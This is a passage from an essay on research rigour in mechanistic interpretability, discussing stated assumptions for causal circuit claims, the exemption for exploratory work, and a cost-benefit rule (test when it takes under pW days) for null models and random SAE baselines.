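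*Stated assumptions* take a page or so to write, plus whatever work is needed to test them. For the indirect-object circuit, Lin and Liu would have the paper state three assumptions and test the first two: that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate parallel ones, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. They answer the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science by saying that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. Authors could avoid the rule by weakening their wording, but that would often be an improvement too.

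No single safeguard can replace the others. SCORE found that different measures of a paper's credibility were only weakly related, so a paper that passes one check may easily fail another.

### Freedom to be wrong

Some researchers will object that exploratory work must be allowed to be wrong. If they had to preregister every experiment, compare the results with null models and repeat them across seeds, they would try fewer ideas. A lead with a one in ten chance of being right may be worth publishing if others can check it quickly. Li and colleagues were wrong about how Othello-GPT represents the board, but the network they published was interesting and the correction came quickly. *Dead Salmons* accepts this argument and exempts work meant to generate hypotheses from its recommendations.

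Published ideas rarely stay exploratory. Other researchers build on them, and a mistake does more harm as more work depends on it. DeepMind's long effort to reduce SAE reconstruction error is an example.

One way to decide whether to run a test is to compare the time it takes with the time it can be expected to save. If a claim has a probability $p$ of failing the test, and its failure would waste $W$ days of other people's work, the test is worth running when it takes less than $pW$ days. For a claim with a 20% chance of failing and 100 days of work resting on it, that is 20 days. A null model that needs one extra run of the network is easily worth including, even for a blog post. Twenty random SAEs may not be worth training for a first report of a curious latent that nobody has used yet, but they would be well worth training if a company planned to cite that latent as evidence that its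 model was safe.
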